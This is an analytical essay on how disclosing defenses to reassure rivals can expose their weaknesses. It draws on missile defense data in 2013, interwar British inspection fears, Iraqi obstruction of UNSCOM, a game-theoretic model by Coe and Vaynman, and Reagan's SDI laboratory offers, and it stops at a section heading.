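# How disclosing defenses can reveal their weaknesses to rivals

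## Why showing a defense can weaken it

Governments that fear one another sometimes try to prove that their weapons and military research are only for protection. They publish figures, invite visitors, accept inspectors or share test data to reassure rivals that these forces and programs are not meant to attack or disarm them. But an observer who learns how a defense works may also learn where it fails. An attacker could use such a gap, which may be an uncovered place, a limit on capacity or a known way to fool the system. This problem has come up in arms inspections, missile defense, biodefense and software security, and it now comes up for AI systems that find or block attacks.

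The United States faced this problem in 2013 with its interceptors, missiles that destroy other missiles in flight. It planned to base them in Romania and Poland and said they were there to stop Iranian missiles, but Russia feared they could also stop its own. According to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Discussing Giving Russia Missile Defense Data* (2013), the Obama administration was looking for ways to ease that fear. In a hearing transcribed in CQ's *House Armed Services Subcommittee on Strategic Forces Holds Hearing* (2013), the head of the Missile Defense Agency confirmed that officials had discussed declassifying the interceptors' "velocity at burnout", their speed when the engine stops. Moscow cared about this speed because, as the journalist David Hoffman had explained at a panel published as Brookings' *Missile Defense* (2012), Russians generally thought that an interceptor slower than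 about 5 kilometers per second could not catch their intercontinental missiles. Disclosing a lower speed might have reassured Russia, but anyone planning an attack would also have learned how fast an interceptor their missiles had to outrun.

### The security dilemma

Russia's worry about a system meant for protection is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain could not protect its shipping without threatening other states, because a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies.

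Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether an observer can tell the weapons and policies that protect a state from those that would let it attack. The second is whether offense or defense has the advantage. This depends partly on whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar the rival spends on attacking forces, and partly on whether, with the forces at hand, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow.

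Together, the variables produce four situations. If offense and defense look alike and attackers have the advantage, even states that want only to keep what they hold must behave like aggressors. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. If they look alike but defenders have the advantage, the dilemma remains but is milder, which Jervis thought was the usual condition in history. If they look different and attackers have the advantage, peaceful states can recognize one another and get warning of an aggressor, though conquest is still possible. If they look different and defenders have the advantage, the world is "doubly stable".

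Disclosure can make a defense easier to recognize as a defense but also easier to attack. An inspector who walks around a radar station may become sure that it is not a missile base, but also learn which way the radar cannot see. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call the conflict between showing enough to prove compliance and hiding enough to stay safe the transparency–security trade-off.

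In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) reviews critics who argue that weapons do not divide into stabilizing and destabilizing kinds, or that states cannot tell which kind a rival is deploying. Jervis partly agrees, noting that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without antiaircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. But forts cannot occupy territory, and a state that relied mostly on them would not be much of a threat.

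Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defense has the advantage, all states tend to adopt defensive forces, so having them proves little about a state's motives. A peaceful state must then make large concessions to show what it wants. On Montgomery's account, states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offense and defense can be told apart and neither has the advantage. These conditions are narrow, which suggests that the disclosures a rival would find convincing will often endanger the state that makes them.

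### How a defense can threaten

Protection on one side can free a state to act on another. Jervis cites a 1936 remark by the German foreign minister, reported by Churchill, that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer enter, the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies.

Two nuclear powers deter each other because each could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country has 300 warheads and its rival has 40 interceptors that never miss. The interceptors are no use against all 300 warheads. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 270, only 30 are left to retaliate, and the interceptors can stop them all. A defense that could not stop a full attack may therefore still stop retaliation. This is why Jervis reverses the usual terms and writes that,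 under deterrence, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense". The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) describes the next step in this reasoning, in which the unprotected side fears that its protected rival feels free to start a war, and so comes under pressure to strike first in a crisis.

American planners reasoned this way about Soviet missile defenses. Sankaran (2025), in *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*, describes how the Pentagon in the 1960s planned against a "greater than expected" threat, a Soviet defense better than even the high-end intelligence estimates predicted. The Pentagon had judged that being able to destroy 20 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry would be enough to deter. By the late 1960s, its forces could destroy 50 percent of the population and 80 percent of industry. Defense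 Secretary Robert McNamara said in 1967 that it made little difference what the evidence indicated, because planners had to assume that even a limited defense could become a highly capable one. It is hard to see how a Soviet disclosure about the system as it then stood could have overcome that assumption.

Research raises the same suspicion before anyone has built a weapon. Jervis's example is antisubmarine warfare. A state that keeps nuclear missiles on submarines studies how to find submarines so that it knows how an enemy might find its own. The same knowledge would help it hunt the enemy's submarines. It could reassure its rival by giving up the research, but then it could no longer be confident that its own submarines were safe. Civilian and military work are similarly hard to separate. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the observation that almost all technology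 has both uses to some degree.

### What a disclosure can reveal

"Disclosing a defense" covers several kinds of fact, and they do not carry the same risk.

| Kind of fact | What it covers | What a rival needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which places and approaches the defense protects | Both reassurance and attack |
| Capacity | How many attacks it can handle at once | Both |
| Performance limits | Speed, range, altitude | Both |
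| Known ways to fool it | Decoys and other tricks that work | Attack |
| Location | Where launchers, radars or laboratories stand | Both: the region for reassurance, the exact site for attack |
| State of repair | Which parts are broken, missing or out of date | Attack |

Coverage and performance limits are especially hard to disclose safely, because the fact that reassures a rival may also be the weakness it could exploit. In the Washington naval agreements of 1922, the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands, and Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one. Japan felt safer because the American bases were open to attack, and no change of wording could have kept that reassurance while removing the exposure. Admitting that one cannot *attack* is much less risky. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he stressed to Kennedy that the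 Soviet Union could not launch a successful attack on the United States, which revealed nothing about how to get through Soviet defenses.

With capacity, a good deal depends on who is counting. The 2013 plan to field 44 long-range interceptors was public. To Russia, with its huge arsenal, the number was mildly comforting. A country with a few dozen missiles could read it as a ceiling on what it would need for saturation, which means defeating a defense by sending more attacks than it can handle at once. (Only a ceiling, because the defender may fire several interceptors at each target.)

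A countermeasure is anything an attacker does to defeat a defense. Information about known countermeasures mostly helps attackers, but a nuclear power that fears losing its ability to retaliate would also be glad to hear that decoys work. It needs to know only that its own missiles would get through. Instructions for fooling the defense are useful mainly to someone who means to use them, and the defender will want to fix the flaw anyway.

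A list of faults is even worse as reassurance, because repairs will make it out of date. How much a disclosure helps an attacker depends heavily on its form. Itemized disclosure gives the condition of each site or component separately. Aggregate disclosure gives a total, average or range that does not identify the parts behind it. For example, knowing that nine in ten launchers work is far less useful to an attacker than knowing the location of the one that doesn't.

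Governments do not follow this sorting exactly. At the 2013 hearing, American officials spoke openly about interceptor numbers and traced a failed intercept test in December 2010 to the newer model's navigation unit. But when a congressman asked how well the system could cover the country with "shoot-look-shoot" (fire once, see whether the shot hit, fire again), he requested a classified answer.

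### The case for openness

A serious argument against secrecy is that it does more harm than the gaps it hides, because a defense deters best when would-be attackers know about it. Maurer summarizes the theory that states are less likely to attack when doing so looks difficult and expensive. But this argument supports disclosing strengths more than disclosing gaps, and a state that advertises only its strengths invites rivals to study what it leaves out.

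Openness also exposes bad designs. In 2012 Representative Loretta Sanchez pointed out that the American long-range interceptor program had succeeded in only about 45 percent of its tests. She wanted the causes found and corrected before the government bought more interceptors (House Armed Services Committee, *Fiscal Year 2013 National Defense Authorization Budget Request for Missile Defense*, 2012). A year later the director of the Missile Defense Agency testified that he had stopped accepting deliveries until engineers had fixed the problem. At the same hearing, the Pentagon's chief tester said that tests had been valuable mostly because they uncovered failures that modeling alone would have missed. Engineers would have learned of those failures without any publicity, but a legislature that can cite a poor record in public can improve the defense by pressing more effectively for repairs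 before purchases.

Secrecy also leaves rivals to guess. Hoffman complained in 2012 that Russians were filling in missing information themselves, not always successfully. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation goes further and calls transparency of strategy the only way that might reassure Moscow and Beijing. It asks each side to explain which threats it means to defend against and how it plans to meet them. A government could share much of this without disclosing its systems' speeds or faults. Supporters of openness and supporters of secrecy disagree partly because they have different facts in mind.

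### Four questions

Which side has the better of it in a given case turns largely on four questions.

Hiding a gap does little good if a rival could find it anyway. Hoffman could estimate the speed of the planned American interceptor from published details. Earlier versions reached about 3.5 kilometers per second, and the new one had a wider upper stage, which might allow 40 to 60 percent more fuel and velocity. Hoffman acknowledged that the estimate was rough. An official figure would have added precision, which would help an attacker, but much less than a first clue would.

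Disclosing a gap is also riskier when the defender will need years to close it. A software company may repair a flaw in days, but the design that corrected the December 2010 interceptor fault did not fly successfully until January 2013, and that flight did not include an intercept. A new interceptor site in the United States would have needed an environmental study lasting 18 to 24 months before construction began.

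Advocates of disclosure can easily overlook whether the rival needs a particular fact to be reassured. Soviet analysts in the 1980s had concluded that President Reagan's proposed missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, would not work within twenty years. Knowing this most damaging fact did not reassure them, and according to Hoffman, who found their papers, they spent years asking what the program was really for. Performance figures can also become outdated. Sankaran quotes Greg Thielmann, a former State Department official, on the interceptors planned for Europe. American officials had once insisted that the interceptors' speed and location made it impossible for them to catch Russian intercontinental missiles, but by 2020 the same interceptors were due for tests against targets of that class. Sometimes no fact is enough to reassure a rival. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed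 Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that both sides must be open to a deal before technical arrangements can matter, and that today they do not seem to be.

Finally, information meant for one rival may reach others. Moscow wanted to know whether the interceptors could catch Russian missiles, while Washington said it had built them to stop Iranian and North Korean ones. Even if the United States could safely tell a Russian general how fast the interceptors flew, the same figure might help an engineer in Tehran. The Pentagon had discussed declassifying the figure, which would make it public.

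## Inspections refused because they would show weakness: Britain in 1932 and Iraq in the 1990s

A disclosure meant to satisfy a rival can also alarm an ally. In the early 1930s the great powers were discussing limits on armies and air forces. France wanted inspectors to check that everyone, above all Germany, kept to the limits, but Britain resisted. Coe and Vaynman found in the British Cabinet's papers that officials were afraid inspectors would see how weak Britain's forces were.

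### Britain's empty cupboard

In 1932 the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, warned that inspectors might find out how much war material Britain held. Some stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which the Admiralty could accept only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the navy minister, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The quantities of certain materials might also reveal parts of Britain's defense plans.

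An enemy who knew what Britain was short of could have estimated how long the country could fight. Ministers were also thinking of France, which Britain had promised to defend against a German attack under the Locarno treaty of 1925. According to the minutes of a meeting in June 1933, permanent and rigorous inspection would tend to show the French that this promise was "of no use at all". Disclosure could therefore endanger Britain and also lose it an ally's trust. But secrecy left France relying on a guarantee that British ministers privately doubted.

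Nobody in this argument thought inspections would fail to catch cheating. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and the British and French governments both believed the supervision had worked. But Britain, unlike the defeated Germany, could refuse inspectors.

American officials had similar fears. They expected the United States to reveal more through inspections than it would learn, and they worried in particular about what Japan might discover about the defenses of the Philippines, then an American possession. Japan knew from the American promise not to fortify the Pacific islands that these defenses would not grow, but it could have learned from inspectors how good they were.

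The same governments did limit their battleships without inspectors, in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long "from one source or another", and the French remarked that it was hard to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". A navy might have hidden a little extra tonnage, but the Admiralty thought small excesses hardly mattered. Warships were also easy to tell from merchant ships. Vaynman and Volpe point to their large guns, heavy armor and advanced engines, and to how differently shipyards built them.

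Armies and aircraft were much harder to watch from outside. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Coe and Vaynman mention one way around this, a ban on making any motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that any new vehicle would be evidence of cheating. The ban would have made inspections unnecessary, but countries would have had to do without trucks and tractors.

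A narrower disclosure might have helped Britain. A country can show that it is respecting a limit by proving only that it is below the limit. Britain could easily have done this for war material, but it wanted to hide how far below the limit it was. A report stating only that Britain was within the limit would have kept the figure from both France and Germany, provided that the inspectors who had counted the shells kept quiet.

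### Saddam's palaces

Iraq in the 1990s was under much heavier suspicion than Britain had been, and with good reason. After Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council banned it from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was to check that Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and missile programs, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear program. The Security Council tied relief from economic sanctions to Iraq's cooperation. This put strong pressure on Iraq, which had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals, according to the book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*.

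Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, ordered his officials to destroy the weapons and hide the evidence of past work on them. In 1995 his son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected, and Iraq then admitted to much more. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once the sanctions ended. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even after the suspension.

Almost all of the obstructed visits involved sensitive sites such as Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office's facilities. Inspectors had good reason to look at both, because the palaces were numerous and large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office was in charge of his personal security. Anyone who searched a palace for weapons, or questioned an officer about them,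 could also learn how Saddam was protected.

Saddam had reason to fear that this knowledge would reach people who wanted him dead. The United States was helping Iraqis who were trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On tapes that American forces captured in 2003, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

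High-level officials in Washington read Saddam Hussein's refusal as guilt. Some intelligence analysts suggested that he might also be protecting himself, but the intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. Iraq had hidden a nuclear program before the Gulf War and most of its biological program until 1995, so the lack of evidence did not surprise them. But the refusal was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a ruler afraid of assassination would have kept inspectors out of his palace whether or not it held weapons. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and found that the weapons did not exist.

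After his capture, Saddam gave another explanation in a June 2004 interview. According to FBI notes quoted by Fox News, he said that inspectors would have shown the Iranians "where to inflict maximum damage to Iraq", and that this worried him more than what the United States might do if he kept the inspectors out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Saddam Hussein lied about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2009) adds that he reluctantly changed his mind about letting them return after the British government published a report based on inaccurate intelligence.

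Hiding Iraq's weak points from Iran is a different motive from the one in the popular theory that Saddam was bluffing and wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman reject the bluffing theory, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for it. The motive of hiding weak points fits the transparency-security trade-off well, except that the rival Saddam feared was a neighbor and not the state demanding the inspections. Still, the tapes from the 1990s are better evidence than the interviews, because a prisoner talking to the FBI had reason to prefer a story about defending his country to one about hiding from his own people. The National Security Archive, a research group that published the interviews, notes that the government withheld one of them entirely and that the series leaves out important subjects.

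*Sanctions with Inspectors* gives the most serious alternative explanation, that Saddam held back mainly because he came to believe no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In 1991 Kamil told the scientist preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration to write only about activities "that are known already", since each new admission might bring more punishment. That August, Saddam complained on tape that he had given up all his weapons and got "not even a piece of bread" in return. If this explanation is right, he would have had little reason to cooperate even with inspectors who leaked nothing.

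The two accounts explain different parts of Saddam's behavior. Fear of punishment accounts for the false declarations of the early 1990s, which had little to do with palaces. It explains less well why Iraq later obstructed visits to the sites closest to Saddam while allowing so many others. *Sanctions with Inspectors* itself gives more weight to the threat to the regime in the later 1990s, especially after 1998, by which time the Clinton administration had made clear that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam did. Coe and Vaynman go too far, though, when they write that without the trade-off the United States could have assured itself of Iraq's compliance and the war would have been avoided. They point out that American investigators searched the whole country at modest cost after the invasion. But Saddam no longer ruled the country by then, and a government bent on removing him probably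 would not have accepted a clean report while he was in power.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said at a panel the association published as *Disarming Iraq* that UNSCOM and the IAEA had rid Iraq of most of its prohibited weapons capabilities without full Iraqi cooperation. But these limited inspections could not convince Washington that none of those capabilities were left.

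### How much openness is enough, and how much is too much

Coe and Vaynman model the problem as a game between two states. State B might arm, and State A wants to prevent it. In each period, A either attacks or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. "Attack" stands for anything costly that A might do in response to B's arming, including sanctions, support for a coup or an arms buildup of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, for example by admitting inspectors, and then accepts or rejects the offer. If B accepts, it can still try to arm in secret, and A may detect the attempt. If the attempt fails, B can try again later.

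If B stays closed, A has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages, which may give it little chance of detecting an attempt. That chance rises if B opens up, but A may also learn things that would help it in a fight.

Without an agreement, B keeps the inspectors out only because openness would make B easier to beat, as Coe and Vaynman explain in an appendix. B is not trying to conceal its arming, since in the model A already knows that B will arm.

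An agreement between two states, A and B, has to remove B's incentive to cheat. A offers B better terms in return for not arming, and withdraws them if it catches B cheating. The faster B could arm, and the more it would gain from new weapons, the more likely A must be to detect an attempt. This sets a minimum level of openness. If intelligence from sources such as spies or satellites is enough to meet that minimum, as it was for battleships, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

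Otherwise B must open up, and A must then prefer keeping the agreement to attacking an opponent whose weak points it can now see. This sets a maximum, which is the highest level of openness that satisfies the security inequality. In simpler letters than Coe and Vaynman use, it is:

1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| τ | The chance that A detects an attempt to arm when B is open, used as the measure of openness |
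| W(τ) | What A can expect from attacking while B is open to that degree |
| δ | How much a gain in the next period counts compared with the same gain now (between 0 and 1) |
| k | What it costs B to try to arm for one period |
| λ | The chance that the attempt succeeds in that period |
| N | What B can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons |
| C | What B can expect, with no agreement in force, if the attempt fails |

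The right-hand side is the total the two states have to share, one unit in each period, with later periods counting for less. The left-hand side adds up what they could get by breaking the agreement. The 1 is the current period's unit, which they have already split by the time B can cheat. A can attack in the next period, while B is still open, which is worth δW(τ). B can throw the inspectors out, pay k and try to arm. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can satisfy both states, and one of them will break the agreement.

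Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ is 0.9, which makes the right-hand side 10, and that the left-hand side without δW(τ) is 4.7. B can then safely open up until δW(τ) reaches 5.3. If inspections reveal little of military use, B may reach that limit only when A has a 0.8 chance of detecting an attempt to arm, but if they reveal a lot, B may reach it at 0.4.

Assume also that deterring B requires at least a 0.6 chance of detection. If the maximum is 0.8, the states can agree on any level from 0.6 to 0.8. If it is 0.4, no deal is possible, because inspections strict enough to deter B would also make B too tempting a target. In general, a deal with inspectors is possible only if the minimum needed for deterrence is no higher than the maximum.

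If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, W would not rise with openness. However tempting it was to cheat, the two states could always reach a deal by increasing inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Both would be better off, because neither would have to pay for an arms race or a war. In this theory, then, distrust alone does not prevent arms control. States fail to agree because the inspections needed to overcome distrust would endanger one of them.

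How dangerous an inspection is depends largely on which other secrets are near what is inspected. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Visits to the bases might have helped the United States choose targets for a future attack.

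Britain fits the model less well than Iraq does. The Admiralty's fear of exposing low stocks fits, but the fear of losing France's confidence does not, because the game has only two players and neither has an ally. Counting a lost ally as part of B's weaker position in a war would not solve this, because A would then be France, and ministers were not worried that France would attack them.

### How well the theory stands up

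Coe and Vaynman chose to study Iraq, the conferences between the world wars and the Cold War because these cases differ in period, weapons and types of state. They add that the arms races in these settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows that the races were large, but it doesn't show that the trade-off caused the spending. A broader sample of failed negotiations might include many in which governments walked away for other reasons.

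The British papers are strong evidence because officials wrote them for one another, whereas what governments tell a rival is less reliable. During the Cold War, American officials sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have considered safe for the United States, expecting Moscow to refuse and lose the "moral high ground". In 1964 the United States publicly offered extensive on-site inspections as part of a freeze on missiles and bombers, while officials in Washington concluded that inspecting the relevant factories was not in the American interest. Neither side's public position revealed what it would have accepted.

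#### Domestic politics

Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opposition, a common explanation for the failure of arms control, is mostly a disagreement between hawks and doves about how much monitoring is enough. If monitoring were harmless, governments could give the hawks as much as they wanted, and the disagreement would end.

This works only if some level of monitoring would satisfy the hawks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that "adequate" monitoring is a political choice. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Opponents of a ban could also point out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was a real possibility, but nobody knew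 how practical it would be, so people who didn't want an agreement could keep raising the minimum assurance they required above the maximum the other side would accept.

Politics can also change how dangerous openness seems. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was willing to accept inspections it had long rejected. According to Coe and Vaynman, this was largely because its leaders had concluded that the military was using secrecy more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that earlier Soviet leaders had also feared that openness to Western audiences would weaken the system's authority at home. Soviet bases had probably changed much less than the leaders' view of them. The trade-off still helps describe the decision, but it cannot by itself explain why Soviet leaders stopped fearing inspectors.

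#### The wish to stay ahead

Another explanation is that powerful states do not want equal limits. Peczeli (2024) argues that great powers have often used arms control to codify their advantages. This explains the terms of agreements better than the trade-off does. The 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave Moscow a reason to refuse even if the inspections had been harmless. France, likewise, wanted inspectors to keep Germany inferior.

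Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to have it by agreement, because that costs less. This is reasonable when both sides expect the same country to stay ahead, but less convincing when the weaker state expects to catch up, since a treaty would keep it behind. Germany and Japan abandoned arms limits in the 1930s after political changes at home, and inspections that revealed no weaknesses would probably not have stopped them.

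Jervis's distinction between offense and defense suggests that states might limit threatening weapons and leave protective ones alone. Coe and Vaynman found little sign of this in the records of the interwar conferences. Delegates argued about which weapons were defensive, but each state tended to call the ones it relied on most defensive.

#### A test on more weapons

Vaynman's later work with Volpe addresses the problem of hand-picked cases by covering every modern-era technology that the two scholars could identify as a weapon or a vehicle for carrying weapons. It includes 24 technologies and 29 episodes, because some technologies changed over time and appear more than once.

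They sort each technology by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which affects how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which affects how much an inspector might learn by accident. The military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb. But nuclear technology is kept fairly separate from everything else, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. The military and civilian uses of drones are also hard to tell apart, but drones are in use almost everywhere.

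Five technologies were widespread and had military uses that were hard to tell apart from civilian ones: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, and space technology since 1970. The only arms control agreement that followed, the Biological Weapons Convention, had major verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same group.

Vaynman and Volpe also correct part of the earlier article. Coe and Vaynman had compared the failed freeze of 1964 with the successful 1972 agreement on missile launchers, SALT I, and credited the difference to spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence could already identify the main Soviet space facilities in 1962, but had trouble telling space rockets from missiles because the two programs used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting their missiles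 in underground silos, and their space rockets were larger and launched from well-known sites. So a deal became possible partly because the weapons had become easier to recognize, not just because the cameras had improved.

This is stronger evidence than that from three chosen settings, although the same two scholars defined the categories and judged where each technology belonged. They also deliberately set politics aside, so their results show which technologies make agreement difficult, but not how often technology was the main obstacle.

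### Letting someone else look

Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party carry out the inspections, with access to everything it needs, and report only whether the state is complying. In principle, this removes the trade-off. France could have learned that Britain was within its limits without learning that British depots were nearly empty.

The state demanding inspections would have to trust the third party to report cheating, and the state admitting inspectors would have to trust it to keep everything else secret. UNSCOM was supposed to be such a third party, but the reported American penetration of its teams shows how the arrangement can fail. Once Saddam had reason to think that some inspectors were working for the CIA, it mattered little to him that they represented the UN.

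The IAEA had more success with West Germany. In 1967, during negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the agency's inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would let the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give them less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe attribute West Germany's acceptance of inspections partly to the isolation of nuclear technology, since an inspector in a civilian reactor would not learn much about the West German army.

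An inspected state may need more than a monitor's promise to keep secrets. Daley, who applies the trade-off to possible agreements on training powerful AI systems, argues that the state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Even narrow reports can reveal more than intended once a rival combines them with satellite images, electricity use and other data. A state deciding how much to show must therefore consider what a rival might work out years later with better tools.

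### When the thing inspected is a defense

Coe and Vaynman do not treat defenses separately, but extending their model to defenses suggests that the trade-off should usually be harsher.

In many of these examples, inspectors could discover a dangerous secret while checking for something else. Saddam's security arrangements had nothing to do with whether he possessed chemical weapons, but inspecting the same buildings could reveal both. Better procedures can sometimes let inspectors check what they came for without learning the secret. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, a sensor at a missile factory could identify a banned missile without exposing the technical details of permitted ones.

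The fact that would reassure a rival about a defense may be the one that must stay secret, as the speed of the American interceptors was. Screening that fact from inspectors would also hide the proof the rival needs.

In the model, each observation that raises A's chance of detecting a violation also raises what A can expect from attacking, so W(τ) rises more steeply and the maximum the inspected state can accept falls. If the minimum stays at 0.6, a state that could have accepted 0.8 for an ordinary weapons factory might accept only 0.4 for its air defenses. Britain's depots came close to this situation, because their low stocks made Britain both harmless to its neighbors and vulnerable.

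The extension does not hold for every defense. If A already knows about a gap, showing it again adds little to W. A third party might be able to confirm that a system stays below an agreed limit without revealing the exact figure, as it could have done for Britain's stocks. W may hardly rise when a nuclear power learns that its missiles would get through, because its rival could still retaliate.

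## American offers to let Moscow see its missile defenses, 1983 to 2013

Three American presidents offered, or considered offering, Moscow a look at their missile defenses to reassure it. Ronald Reagan offered to open the laboratories of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and share any defense they produced. George W. Bush's officials proposed letting Russians visit the bases planned for Poland and the Czech Republic. Under Barack Obama, the Pentagon considered telling Russia how fast its interceptors flew. None of these efforts produced an agreement, and fear of exposing a weakness was only part of the reason.

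### Reagan's open laboratories

Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 as research on a shield against nuclear missiles. It included work on lasers and particle beams, and some of the weapons might have operated from space. Soviet leaders feared that the shield would free the United States to strike first.

When Reagan met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985, he tried to answer this fear with two offers. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that Soviet scientists could visit American laboratories to check whether anyone there was developing an offensive weapon. He also promised that whichever country developed a workable defense would share it, so that neither could threaten the other while it alone was protected.

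Laboratory visits could have shown the Soviets what the researchers were trying to build and which approaches had failed. Sharing the finished system could have revealed far more, because Soviet engineers could have tried one decoy after another against their own copy until something got through. This was an obvious reason for Americans to object to sharing, since the Soviet Union had most of the missiles the shield would have to stop.

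Reagan's plan dealt with the danger partly through the order of its steps. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he told his advisers in June 1986 that both countries should be free to continue their research. When either was ready to test a defense, it would invite the other to watch. Neither would deploy anything until they had agreed to reduce their ballistic missiles, and deployment would then keep pace with the reductions. Each would share its system once tests had shown that it worked. The Soviet Union would therefore have had fewer missiles to use against the American system by the time Soviet engineers had a copy. Defense Secretary Weinberger wrote in *Memorandum for the Record* that the shared system would guard against missiles built by third countries, not the ones the two powers were going to eliminate.

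The tests were the weak point in this plan, because Soviet observers would have watched them while the Soviet Union still had its full arsenal, and a failure might have shown them how to beat the system. Reagan also hoped eventually to share the defense with "all the responsible nations of the world", which would have revealed its design to many more governments. His staff had not worked out how to do any of this. The State Department's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council* list finding a way to share the benefits with the Soviets among the tasks still to be done.

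Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer. At Geneva he asked, with some emotion, why Reagan would not believe him when he said the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan replied that nobody could tell Americans to rely on his personal faith rather than on a sound defense. Gorbachev was similarly unwilling to trust Reagan's promise to share, and pointed out that the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies.

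Gorbachev was more receptive to open laboratories, but only if the two countries first banned space weapons. He thought a visit would prove little without a ban. A weapon built to hit missiles might also be able to hit targets on the ground, and researchers often made unexpected discoveries. Reagan acknowledged that lasers and particle beams could be used as weapons, but said the American ones were for stopping missiles. A Soviet scientist who toured a laboratory in 1985 and found no offensive weapon could not have known what it would contain in 1990.

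Gorbachev wanted open laboratories so that he could check that the United States was obeying any ban, while Reagan offered to open them as a reason not to have a ban.

The same disagreement wrecked their next summit, at Reykjavik in October 1986. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 already restricted missile defenses, and both men were willing to promise to keep it for ten years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*, Gorbachev wanted to amend the treaty to allow only laboratory research, while Reagan wanted an explicit understanding that it also allowed development and testing, though not deployment. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* shows Reagan reading aloud his last written proposal, which still included "research, development, and testing". The talks failed over whether missile defense work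 could go beyond the laboratory, rather than over access to the laboratories.

Some of the diplomats involved thought Gorbachev had made a mistake by not pressing Reagan for a written commitment on sharing and open laboratories. The National Security Archive recounts that Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, called this a "strategic error." Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, also thought Gorbachev had missed an opportunity. Gorbachev would have risked little by asking, because if Reagan had signed, Soviet scientists would have gained access to the laboratories, and if he had refused, Gorbachev could have said publicly that the offer was empty.

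Even with a signed agreement, Gorbachev would have had to rely on a later president to hand over the most advanced weapons technology the United States had. Secretary of State George Shultz expected a decision on deployment to be five or six years away, and Reagan had to leave office in January 1989. Reagan seems to have meant the offer seriously. In his June guidance he wrote that the Soviets opposed SDI because they "genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage", but he would not accept the limit that they thought would protect them.

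### Russian visitors in Poland and the Czech Republic

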